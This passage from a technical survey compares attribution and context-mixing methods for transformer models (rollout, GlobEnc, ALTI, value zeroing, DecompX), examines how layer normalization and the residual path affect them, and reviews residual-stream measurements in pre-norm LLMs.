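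Rollout multiplies twelve matrices, which could magnify a small error in each, so the group also tested single layers. They adapted the hidden token attribution of Brunner's group to measure how strongly each of a layer's output vectors responds to each input vector. On 256 SST-2 sentences, the matrices with LN1 alone again agreed considerably less with this measure than those with neither or both normalizations, so the problem doesn't arise only in rollout.

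The decomposition of the attention block is still exact for the output of LN1, but that output is a poor substitute for the output of the layer. The single-layer measure runs to the end of the encoder layer, and saliency runs to the prediction. Rollout also treats the end of one matrix as the start of the next, but a matrix that stops at LN1 ends before the next one starts.

### A few dimensions with extreme weights

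Modarressi's group looked at the few dimensions with outlying $\gamma$ values, which earlier research had found to affect a model's performance strongly. Across these dimensions, they found a large negative correlation between the $\gamma$ values of LN1 and LN2, so LN2 tends to have a low weight where LN1 has a high one. They speculate that the two sets of outliers partly cancel when a score includes both, which would explain why including LN2 undoes the harm from including LN1 alone.

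A calculation shows how a single dimension could do this. Suppose two tokens, A and B, contribute vectors of 768 entries. Every entry of A's vector has size 0.1, and every entry of B's has size 0.05 except one, which has size 1. Suppose also that LN1 multiplies that dimension by 4 and LN2 multiplies it by 0.25. The calculation leaves out mean subtraction and the common divisors.

| Measure | Token A | Token B |
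|---|---|---|
| Length before normalization | 2.77 | 1.71 |
| Length after LN1 | 2.80 | 4.23 |
| Length after LN1 and LN2 | 2.77 | 1.71 |
| Sum of absolute entries before normalization | 76.8 | 39.4 |
| Sum of absolute entries after LN1 | 77.1 | 42.4 |

B has a much smaller Euclidean length than A before LN1 and a much larger one after it. LN2 restores the original order. Euclidean length squares each entry, so one large entry can outweigh hundreds of small ones. If we add up the absolute values instead, LN1 hardly affects the comparison.

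The conjecture fits the results well, but a more direct test would be to leave the outlier dimensions out when computing the lengths. If those dimensions are the cause, the scores with LN1 alone should then recover.

### Why did LN2 make no difference to ALTI?

In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues also tested LN2 by adding it to their own score, ALTI, and found that it made little difference. ALTI uses the contribution vectors after LN1 but ranks tokens by how close their vectors are to the attention block's output. To compare ALTI with and without LN2, the researchers removed the highest-ranked words from SST-2 sentences and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Across ten BERT models trained from different seeds, the two versions did about equally well. The researchers report similar patterns for other models and datasets.

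The choice of norm may explain the difference. ALTI measures distance by adding up absolute differences (the $\ell_1$ norm), while GlobEnc uses Euclidean length (the $\ell_2$ norm). Ferrando's group chose $\ell_1$ partly because $\ell_2$ gives outlier dimensions so much weight. If LN1's outliers barely change an $\ell_1$ score, as in the example with A and B, LN2 has little to correct.

But their other experiments suggest that the norm is only a small part of the explanation. They scored several methods by comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-ranked tokens, where higher is better. For BERT on SST-2, the results were:

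| Method | Normalizations included | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of contribution vectors | LN1 | 0.134 |
| Length of contribution vectors (GlobEnc) | LN1 and LN2 | 0.174 |
| Closeness to the output, $\ell_2$ | LN1 | 0.300 |
| Closeness to the output, $\ell_1$ (ALTI) | LN1 | 0.317 |

Replacing length with closeness more than doubles the score, even with LN1 alone and the $\ell_2$ norm. Changing the norm then adds only 0.017, although it adds more in RoBERTa, where the score rises from 0.230 to 0.269. Closeness may be more robust because it takes direction into account. A large entry in an outlier dimension always makes a vector longer, but it brings the vector closer to the output only if the output has an entry of the same sign in that dimension.

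The two groups also used different tests. Rank correlation depends on the order of all the tokens, including those that hardly matter, while a removal test depends mostly on the highest-ranked ones. In the removal tests, adding LN2 to the length-based score improved comprehensiveness in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but most gains were small. For RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.064 to 0.065. None of these changes was close in size to the jump from −0.21 to 0.77.

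Separating these explanations properly would require testing the length-based score with LN1 alone and the $\ell_1$ norm, and ALTI with the $\ell_2$ norm and LN2. If the norm is responsible, the length-based score should do well without LN2, and ALTI should benefit from including it.

### The low mixing ratio doesn't depend on LN1

BERT-base's mixing ratio of 18.8% includes LN1 but not LN2, so it is measured at the point in the layer where the length-based scores perform so badly. But the residual path also dominates without layer normalization, where the ratio is 22.3%. If LN2 reverses much of LN1's scaling, the ratio after both should be closer to 22% than to 19%, ignoring the feed-forward network.

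LN1 can change which tokens mix more than others while barely changing the average mixing ratio. Kobayashi and colleagues compared each token's mixing ratio with its frequency rank, where the most common word has rank 1. In BERT-base, common words take in more context than rare ones, but the rank correlation weakens from −0.84 without LN1 to −0.54 with it. In BERT-medium, including LN1 changes the correlation from −0.41 to −0.02, and in BERT-small it reverses the sign, from −0.22 to 0.19. Anyone reporting how word frequency relates to mixing should therefore specify where in the layer they measured mixing.

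### What happens when the feed-forward network is included?

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* fills the gap that GlobEnc leaves. It divides the nonlinear step among the tokens with integrated gradients, a method that averages a function's gradient along the straight line from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input. Suppose the tokens contribute the numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to one input of the nonlinear function $g$, and these add up to $z$. Since $g(0) = 0$, token $j$'s part of the output is

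$$z_j \int_0^1 g'(tz)\,dt = z_j\,\frac{g(z)}{z} \qquad (z \neq 0)$$

The decomposition multiplies every token's number by the same factor, $g(z)/z$, so the parts add up exactly to $g(z)$. Like $s(y)$ in layer normalization, this factor depends on all the tokens, but the decomposition treats it as fixed.

The study then compared the matrix of contributions before and after each component. It measured change as one minus the rank correlation between the two matrices, so 0 means all entries kept their order. In BERT-base, the average change was 0.21 for the feed-forward network and 0.27 for LN2. The network often strengthened links between tokens that belong together, such as "soap" and "opera". But the later components undid much of its effect, and the matrix at the end of the layer was fairly similar to the one after LN1. This is surprising because GlobEnc's scores behave so differently with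 and without LN2. One possible reason is that rank correlation ignores the sizes of the entries, while rollout multiplies them.

The second residual path and LN2 both weaken the feed-forward network's effect. In most layers, the residual path carries vectors more than twice as long as the network's output, and LN2 tends to have small $\gamma$ values in the few dimensions where that output is extreme. When the researchers ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest $\gamma$, about eight of BERT-base's 768, the network's average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09. A few dimensions can therefore rearrange a map based on vector lengths, as the conjecture about LN1 and LN2 requires, although here the extreme values come from the feed-forward network's output rather than LN1's weights.

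## Do whole-block scores identify the tokens that matter better than attention-only scores?

Scores that cover the whole attention block usually identify important tokens better than raw attention weights. They don't reliably beat attention norms, the attention-only score that also accounts for vector length. In GlobEnc, scores correlate better with gradient saliency when they include the residual path, but results are less consistent in tests based on removing words or finding a word known to decide the answer. The results also depend heavily on how a score turns each contribution vector into a single number.

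### Deleting the top-ranked words

If a score is faithful, deleting the tokens it ranks highest should make the model much less sure of its prediction. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with two standard measures. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, $x \setminus r_k$ the input without the top-ranked $k$% of tokens, and $r_k$ those tokens alone. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\big(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\big(f(x) - f(r_k)\big)$$

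with $B = \{0, 5, 10, 20, 50\}$. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low, because the important tokens alone should be enough to keep the prediction.

Deleting 0% of the tokens changes nothing, so only four terms of comprehensiveness can differ from zero. The formula divides their sum by six, so the maximum score is 0.67. A score of 0.317 means an average fall of 48 percentage points over the four deletions, and 0.074 means a fall of 11 points.

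The table gives the results for BERT on short movie reviews (SST-2), long movie reviews (IMDB) and a verb-agreement task, in which the model predicts whether a masked verb is singular or plural.

| Method | SST-2, comprehensiveness | SST-2, sufficiency | IMDB, comprehensiveness | Agreement, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
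| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

GlobEnc does much better than rollout that assigns the residual connection a fixed share of one half, but it also changes the measure and the treatment of normalization. The comparison doesn't include attention norms, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from accounting for more of the block than attention.

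Deletion also produces inputs unlike the text from which the model learned the task. The prediction for a review missing half of its words may change for that reason alone. All the methods delete the same number of tokens, which keeps the comparison fairly even, but a method can still score better by choosing words whose removal garbles the sentence. Deletion also allows the attention weights among the remaining tokens to change, whereas contribution vectors are computed with those weights fixed.

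### ALTI measures closeness instead of length

ALTI computes token $j$'s share $c_{i,j}$ from the distance $d_{i,j}$ between its contribution vector and the block's output:

$$d_{i,j} = \big\|\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}\big\|_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - d_{i,j}\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|\tilde{x}_i\|_1 - d_{i,k}\big)}$$

A token's share $c_{i,j}$ is larger the closer its vector is to the output. The share is zero if the vector is further from the output than the zero vector is. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of shares, as in GlobEnc.

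In the four-entry example, the output of LN1 was $(1.36, 0.19, -1.36, -0.19)$ and the context contributed $(0, 0.19, 0, -0.19)$. ALTI gives the context a share of 12%, the same as the mixing ratio. The two measures differ when the context opposes the token's own contribution. If the context vector before LN1 is $(-0.6, 0, 0.6, 0)$, the mixing ratio is 21%, but ALTI gives the context 0% because its vector points away from the output. This fits the earlier observation that such a context leaves the output unchanged, but 0% would be a poor result if the opposing vector carried information the model needed.

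Ferrando's group had another reason to consider direction. In BERT, the attention block's outputs for different tokens tend to point in similar directions, while the contribution vectors are more spread out, especially in the early layers. Two vectors of the same length can therefore differ a lot in how far they move a token towards its actual output.

Replacing only length with closeness improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.134 to 0.300 for BERT on SST-2, but some gains were small, such as the rise from 0.315 to 0.357 for DistilBERT on the agreement dataset.

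By comparison, going from rollout of attention weights to whole-block lengths raises comprehensiveness on SST-2 from 0.074 to 0.134. Switching from length to closeness has nearly three times that effect, without including any more of the layer's components. ALTI's success is good evidence for closeness as a measure, but it doesn't show how much the residual path and LN1 contribute. Testing that would require applying the same measure to the output of attention alone, which Ferrando's group didn't do.

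ALTI's rankings are also more stable than those of gradient methods. Across ten BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights, the top quarter of tokens overlapped more for ALTI than for the gradient scores. Stability is desirable if the ten models reach their predictions in the same way, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness by itself, since a method that always ranked tokens from left to right would also be perfectly stable.

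### Value zeroing and a known cue word

A more direct test uses sentences in which one word is known to determine the answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses this test to evaluate its own score, value zeroing. Value zeroing sets token $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head of a layer and leaves all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. It then runs the rest of the encoder layer as usual, including the residual connections, both normalizations and the feed-forward network. Token $j$'s score for token $i$ is the cosine distance between token $i$'s new and original outputs.

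For $j \neq i$, value zeroing removes exactly the vector $y_j$ from the sum that enters LN1, so it starts from the same quantity as the contribution vectors. But it then recomputes the standard deviation and the feed-forward network, so it needs no approximation for the nonlinear step. This requires recomputing the layer once for every token.

The researchers tested the scores on 2,138 sentences from five grammatical agreement tasks in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one word. They masked the word that has to agree and marked the cue, such as "pictures" in the sentence about Martha. They measured what share of the mask token's scores falls on the cue (the dot-product test) and how high the cue ranks by score (average precision).

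By both measures, value zeroing highlights the cue more than the other context-mixing scores do in every layer of BERT. Raw attention weights do worse than random numbers. Attention norms do much better than raw weights, but adding the residual path and LN1 to the norm-based score makes BERT appear unable to use the cue at all, even though it gets nearly all of these sentences right.

Two further tests compare the scores with something outside them:

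- **Probing.** Researchers trained classifiers to tell from the mask token's vector at each layer whether the cue is singular or plural. They then correlated the classifiers' success with the share of the score on the cue, layer by layer.
- **Blank-out.** They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder, recorded how far the probability of the correct word fell, and correlated these falls with the scores after rollout.

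The rank correlations for pre-trained BERT were:

| Score | With probing | With blank-out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Attention norms | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Norms with the residual path | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Norms with the residual path and LN1 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| GlobEnc (without rollout in the probing test) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ALTI (without rollout in the probing test) | −0.01 | 0.17 |
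| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

### How can including a real component make a score worse?

On the dot-product test, a score that includes the residual path can appear less accurate than one that omits it, even though the path is part of the computation. The formulas for the scores suggest why, but this explanation is a deduction, not an experimental result.

Suppose that in some layer, the mask token's row contains a length of 0.4 for the cue "pictures", 0.1 for the mask token itself and 0.5 for all other tokens together. The cue's share is 40%. If adding the residual path raises the mask token's own length to 4, the cue's share falls to $0.4 / 4.9$, or 8%, which is less than the 10% that random scores would give it on average in a ten-token sentence. "Pictures" still contributes as much as before relative to the other words, but the dot-product test counts everything assigned to the mask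 token as a failure to find the cue.

The residual path changes only a token's own entry within a layer, so the whole difference between 0.52 and −0.35 must come from the mask token's score for itself. A uniform fall in the cue's share wouldn't affect a rank correlation across layers, so the mask token's share must also vary enough between layers to change how they rank by the cue's share.

Average precision limits the problem but doesn't remove it. With a single cue token, average precision equals one divided by the cue's rank. The residual path can lift only the mask token above the cue, so the cue drops by at most one place. A drop from first to second still halves average precision, from 1 to 0.5, while a drop from fifth to sixth lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.17.

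Value zeroing avoids this penalty because it leaves the residual path in place and doesn't score it. Attention norms are the fairer comparison because they don't score the residual path either. Value zeroing beats them on both the dot product and average precision, so its advantage isn't just a result of how the test treats the residual path. It could come from including the feed-forward network, from measuring the change in direction instead of length, or from both.

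### Probing measures what has accumulated

The probing correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is computed over only twelve layers. With so few points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Value zeroing's 0.65 just passes and attention norms' 0.52 doesn't, but the gap between them is far too small to show that one method is better.

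The test also favours scores that rise with depth. The probing classifiers become steadily more successful from layer to layer, so correlating a score with their success is almost the same as correlating it with the layer number. The gradient scores in this test instead increase towards the input, which produces correlations between −0.86 and −0.97. The study takes this as a sign that gradients are unreliable for single layers. However, a score could also fall with depth for a good reason. Once the mask token's vector encodes that "pictures" is plural, the residual path can carry this information upwards, so later layers don't need to get it again, though probing would still find it in all of them.

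A measure of context mixing should instead track the *increase* in probing success from one layer to the next. The study has some evidence that value zeroing does this. In fine-tuned BERT, the probing score (the compression of the labels, where 1 means no better than guessing) rises from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value zeroing also shows the mask token drawing more on the cue at these layers.

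### Blanking out one token at a time

Blank-out is closer to a test of faithfulness because it measures changes in the prediction. Value zeroing again does best, but its correlation is only 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning. Low correlations are expected because rank correlation gives every token the same weight, although only the cue determines the right answer. The effects of most other tokens are probably small and their order partly arbitrary.

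In this test, whole-block scores show no clear advantage over attention norms. ALTI reaches 0.17 and attention norms 0.19, while the length-based whole-block scores are all close to zero. This contrasts with the saliency results on SST-2, where including the residual path raised the correlation considerably. Both tests use rollout, but they differ in task and in which row of the matrix they use. The sentiment test uses the classification token's row, and the agreement test uses the mask token's.

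The mask token's own entry could again explain part of the difference. If a score ranks all ten tokens of a sentence correctly, with the mask token last, moving the mask token to first place lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.45. Whether a score misplaces the mask token this way depends on how much blanking out that token affects the prediction. Repeating the test on only the other tokens would show whether the mask token contributes to the difference.

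### DecompX keeps the vectors instead of using rollout

Rollout reduces every contribution vector to one number before it combines the layers, which discards the vector's direction. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying the vectors themselves through the model. At each layer, they write a token's vector as a sum of parts that belong to the original input tokens, and pass each part through attention separately:

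$$x_i^{(l)} = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^{(l)}, \qquad z_{i \leftarrow k}^{(l)} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\, x_{j \leftarrow k}^{(l)}\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Here $z_{i \leftarrow k}^{(l)}$ is the part of the attention output that comes from input token $k$, before the biases. If information from "pictures" reaches the mask token through "Martha", DecompX still keeps it in a separate vector for "pictures". The residual connections add the parts that come from the same input token, and the normalizations distribute over the parts as before. For the feed-forward network, DecompX uses the same factor, $g(z)/z$, as the decomposition based on integrated gradients.

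DecompX also carries its decomposition through the classifier on top of the encoder. This gives each token a positive or negative number for each class, and the numbers for a class add up to the model's score for that class. GlobEnc and ALTI stop at the classification token's final vector, so their scores don't show whether a word raises or lowers the score for the predicted class.

Modarressi's group evaluated the method on fine-tuned BERT by replacing the top-ranked tokens with mask tokens instead of deleting them. BERT was pre-trained on text with many mask tokens, so these inputs should be less unfamiliar to it. The table gives the average fall in the predicted class's probability, and a larger fall is better. QNLI is a question-answering task, and the other three tasks are the ones used to compare GlobEnc with saliency.

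| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

ALTI beats GlobEnc on all four tasks, so its advantage over GlobEnc doesn't depend on deleting words. Its lead over integrated gradients is less certain, because integrated gradients do better on MNLI and QNLI. Ferrando's group had used only sentiment and agreement tasks.

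The full DecompX is far ahead of every other method, but much of its lead comes from including the classifier. Without it, DecompX falls below even GlobEnc on SST-2 and below ALTI on HateXplain. Including the classifier makes sense for explaining a prediction, because a token can contribute a long vector that has no effect on the classifier's output. But it also means that DecompX's high scores are only partly evidence that it measures context mixing more accurately. Removing the classifier also changes the measure, because the researchers no longer have class scores and must go back to vector length.

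GlobEnc with the feed-forward network and DecompX without the classifier both measure vector length. They differ mainly in that GlobEnc uses rollout, while DecompX carries the vectors through the layers. Carrying the vectors improves the result on three tasks but lowers it on SST-2, from 0.326 to 0.288. Removing the feed-forward network from the full DecompX lowers its result on SST-2 from 0.627 to 0.494 but makes almost no difference on QNLI (0.453 to 0.452). How biases are treated makes little difference on any of the tasks.

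Modarressi and colleagues also tested value zeroing with rollout on RoBERTa, and it did poorly on SST-2 and MNLI. They attribute its earlier success to a flaw in the blank-out test. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective may leave the prediction unchanged because the other remains, so both words appear unimportant. This objection to blanking out single words is fair for sentiment analysis but weaker for the agreement sentences, where the cue is the only word that gives the answer. Value zeroing may work better for agreement than for sentiment, and Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in setup could have contributed to the result.

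### Gradients are a disputed reference

Several studies, including the one that introduced GlobEnc, use gradients as the standard for judging other scores. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that different gradient scores can disagree. For example, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested how highly various scores rank a verb's subject in natural sentences, using the average of one divided by the subject's rank. In BERT-base, the size of the gradient scored 0.718, but gradient-times-input scored only 0.316, against 0.149 for random scores.

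That doesn't directly discredit the GlobEnc evaluation, because Arras et al. sum the signed products of gradient and input, so positive and negative entries can cancel, while GlobEnc's reference takes the length of the vector of products. But in the deletion tests of Ferrando et al., the length version had a comprehensiveness of only 0.199 for BERT on SST-2, well below ALTI's 0.317. A method that reproduced its ranking exactly would get the same score, so a high correlation with saliency doesn't guarantee that a method will do well when words are actually removed.

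Tests with a known cue avoid this circularity, but they depend on marking the right word. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI by tracing the score of a predicted word back to the input. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier evaluation of it had marked the first subject in the sentence as the cue, even when that subject belonged to a different verb. With the correct subjects marked, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. It was the best method on GPT-2, but on Llama-3.2-1B it scored 0.62, while AttnLRP, which also passes credit back through the attention weights, scored 0.81. The researchers couldn't explain why the ranking changes between model families. They didn't run ALTI-Logit on BERT because it would need a substantial redesign for post-norm models.

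### Newer tests on larger models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that a faithfulness test can give higher results to scores that keep more of the text, even if they don't identify the tokens that matter. The test is a softer alternative to deletion, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores got 0.132 for preserving the prediction and value zeroing got 0.032. The random scores were larger on average, so they kept about 80 words, while value zeroing kept 8.

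Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, value zeroing then scored almost the same as raw attention from the last layer for preserving the prediction. The averages over five datasets were 0.463 against 0.461 in one model and 0.495 against 0.493 in the other. When the test removed important words instead, the differences were again small (0.516 against 0.507, and 0.766 against 0.768). Random scores did about as well (0.499 and 0.779), so at least on average, that version of the test hardly distinguishes these methods from chance.

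Other recent comparisons include successors of the BERT-era scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested Information Flow Routes, a context-mixing method that Ferrando and Voita developed in 2024, on questions about images. For correctly answered questions, it scored almost the same as rollout when the researchers inserted the most important parts of the input first (0.542 against 0.541, higher is better), and somewhat better when they deleted those parts first (0.399 against 0.429, lower is better). *DePass* (2025), which uses a decomposed forward pass, reports better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than other methods on Qwen-2-7B. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) propagates the predicted word backwards through the model instead of scoring tokens by attention alone, and uses DePass, Information Flow Routes and rollout as baselines on Llama-3.1-8B.

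## Does the residual path also dominate in pre-norm encoders, decoders and vision models?

BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm models, so their low mixing ratios may not hold for pre-norm models, where nothing rescales the residual path and its vectors can grow with depth. In LLaMA-13B, a pre-norm decoder with 40 layers, the attention output is longer than the residual vector in layer 1 but only 8% as long in layer 40.

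### The decomposition for a pre-norm layer

With $\text{LN}(x_j)$ in place of $x_j$ inside attention and no normalization after the sum, the new vector of token $i$ in a pre-norm attention block is

$$x_i' = \underbrace{\sum_h \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)} f^{(h)}\big(\text{LN}(x_j)\big)}_{c_i} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_h \alpha_{i,i}^{(h)} f^{(h)}\big(\text{LN}(x_i)\big)}_{a_i} \;+\; x_i$$

and the mixing ratio is $\|c_i\| / (\|c_i\| + \|a_i + x_i\|)$. In a decoder, the weights on later tokens are zero. As in BERT, the residual path can't reorder the other tokens within a layer.

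The formula also applies to pre-norm encoders such as ModernBERT and to pre-norm vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches. But the lengths of the three parts depend on the trained weights, so the proportions measured in language decoders may not hold for vision transformers or newer encoders.

The residual path carries $x_i'$ forward without rescaling it, but the feed-forward network receives a normalized copy. One can therefore also measure the contributions after that normalization, which distributes over the sum just as LN1 does. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) does this for GPT-2, keeping the tokens' contributions separate until after the residual connection and layer normalization.

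The choice matters because this normalization can rearrange the contributions considerably. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* reports how much it changes the order of the entries in GPT-2's contribution matrix, on a scale where 0 means no change. The normalization changes the order by 0.38 on average, while the feed-forward network changes it by only 0.15. The proportions on the residual path can therefore differ from those in the normalized copy that the next sublayer uses.

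### A longer vector makes the same update count for less

Layer normalization removes the length of its input. If every $x_j$ were twice as long, $\text{LN}(x_j)$ would be the same, and so would the attention weights and the attention output. Only the residual term would double. For example, if the context vector has length 3 and the token's own term grows from length 10 to length 40, the mixing ratio falls from 23% to 7%:

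$$\frac{3}{3 + 10} = 0.23, \qquad \frac{3}{3 + 40} = 0.07$$

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes the growth in the residual stream's length to accumulation, since the stream is a running total to which every attention and feed-forward sublayer adds a vector. A new vector can shorten the total if it points the opposite way. But in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that each layer's update is roughly at right angles to the residual stream, so the squared lengths add up and the total grows.

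As a simple baseline, suppose that the initial vector and every update have length 1 and are all orthogonal. The residual vector entering the $k$-th sublayer then has length $\sqrt{k}$, so the update is $1/\sqrt{k}$ times as long. With two sublayers per layer, the attention output in layer $\ell$ is $1/\sqrt{2\ell - 1}$ times as long as the residual vector it is added to. This ratio falls from 1 in the first layer to 0.11 in the fortieth.

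Training could counteract this by giving later layers larger weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that most training procedures include weight decay, which discourages this by penalizing large weights.

### Measurements in Llama and Qwen models

The figures for LLaMA-13B come from Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-free Pruning of Self-attention Layers in LLMs*. They divided the summed lengths of the attention outputs over all tokens by the summed lengths of the vectors on the residual path. The table lists their ratios next to the simple baseline. The third column gives attention's share of the combined length, $r/(1+r)$, for each measured ratio $r$.

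| Layer | Measured ratio | Attention's share | Baseline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 58% | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | 0.4–0.5 | 29–33% | 0.58–0.38 |
| 5–16 | about 0.3 | 23% | 0.33–0.18 |
| after 22 | below 0.15 | below 13% | 0.15 or less |
| 40 | 0.08 | 7% | 0.11 |

So the residual path dominates from layer 2 on. Attention's share in layers 5 to 16 is close to the 22% that context has in BERT-base before LN1, and it is much lower in later layers. The two measures differ slightly because the LLaMA ratio also counts what a token receives by attending to itself.

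The LLaMA figure is also a ratio of sums, which gives more weight to tokens with long vectors. Suppose 99 tokens have residual vectors of length 10, one has a residual vector of length 1,000, and all 100 receive attention outputs of length 3. The ratio of sums is 0.15, although the ratio for each of the 99 tokens is 0.3. An average of per-token ratios would weight every token equally.

Saikumar and Varghese explain the fall with an "Attention Suppression Hypothesis", in which deep attention layers learn during training to mute their output. The baseline casts some doubt on this, because it reaches nearly the same value at layer 40 without any muting. But it matches the measurements less closely in between. The measured ratio stays near 0.3 up to layer 16 and then falls more steeply than the baseline, so accumulation alone doesn't explain the whole curve.

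Their argument from cosine similarity is also inconclusive, because an update in the same direction as $x_i$ leaves the vector's direction unchanged however long the update is. They therefore can't infer that the update is close to zero from the vector having almost the same direction before and after attention. The measured lengths are better evidence. An update at right angles to $x_i$ turns the vector by about 17 degrees if it is 0.3 times as long as $x_i$, and by less than 5 degrees if it is 0.08 times as long.

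The ratio of a sublayer's output to the residual vector can fall because the output shrinks or because the residual vector grows, so the two lengths need to be measured separately. Csordás and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The residual vector grows rapidly with depth, and the sublayer outputs seem to grow more slowly. At least in this model, then, the ratio can fall without the outputs approaching zero.

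The relative size of the updates is fairly steady in the first half of the model and drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rises again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions behave similarly. In the Qwen 3 models, later layers keep more of their influence, and in the 32B version the early layers seem less important than the late ones. All of these models are pre-norm, so the growth of the residual vector doesn't produce the same pattern in every model.

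### Small updates can still change the prediction

A small update can have a large effect if it lies in a direction that the output layer is sensitive to. Csordás and colleagues therefore also ran the model with one layer skipped at a time, omitting both its attention and its feed-forward network. They measured how much this changed the later layers' updates and the predicted probabilities.

Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the updates of later layers, but it changed the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore make small changes to the residual vector that matter for the prediction at that position, and a measure based only on the length of those changes would miss their effect.

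By contrast, skipping a layer in the second half of the model only at earlier positions had very little effect on predictions at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The first half of the model therefore seems to compute most of the information that later positions use from earlier ones. Because the test removes whole layers, it doesn't separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward network. It also records the largest effect over tokens and prompts, so it doesn't show the effect on a typical token.

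Saikumar and Varghese removed only attention sublayers, taking out 8 to 16 of the 40 in two versions of LLaMA-13B without retraining, so that the residual vector went straight to the feed-forward network. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the full model's. This is stronger evidence than the length ratios provide that many attention updates are dispensable, at least for these tasks.

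However, the removed sublayers may still have contributed substantially. The researchers chose them by the size of the product of the query and key matrices, $\|W_Q W_K^\top\|_F$. When this product is small, all attention scores are close to zero, and the softmax spreads the weights almost evenly. Each token then receives roughly the average of the available value vectors, and this average can be a long vector. The paper's derivation subtracts this shared average before concluding that attention has no effect.

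The choice of tasks may matter too. Csordás and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, models were robust to skipping and removing layers on most tasks but not on mathematics, which none of the seven tasks tests.

### Do deep layers need context in what they pass on?

Retraining a model with a changed architecture can show whether a certain kind of information is needed at all, because the model has a chance to adapt. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed what deep layers pass from one position to another. Normally, a layer computes a token's value vector from its current residual vector, which already contains context. They instead computed it from the token's original embedding, while the queries and keys still used the residual vector.

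They trained several versions of a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, each with the same amount of compute. The loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

| Source of the value vectors | Layers changed | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector (standard) | none | 0.854 |
| Residual vector, learned scale | last 4 | 0.858 |
| Original embedding, learned scale | last 4 | 0.845 |
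| Both, learned scales | last 4 | 0.845 |
| First layer's value vectors | last 4 | 0.849 |
| First layer's value vectors | all 12 | 0.872 |

In the last four layers, value vectors without context worked slightly better than standard ones, and adding the standard ones back brought no gain. The learned scale can't explain the improvement, because giving the standard value vectors one made the loss slightly worse. Removing context from the value vectors in all twelve layers, however, was harmful. The early and middle layers apparently need to pass on information that earlier layers have already combined.

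This fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that late computations at one position hardly affect later positions. The changed layers still mix context, but they pass on the identities of the other words instead of what the model has computed about them.

The experiment leaves the residual path unchanged, so it doesn't measure how much of the original token remains there. It suggests that deep layers could use information about the original token that they can't easily extract from the residual vector. Otherwise, supplying the embedding again should have made little difference. The improvement is only about 1%, though, so the difficulty can't be severe.

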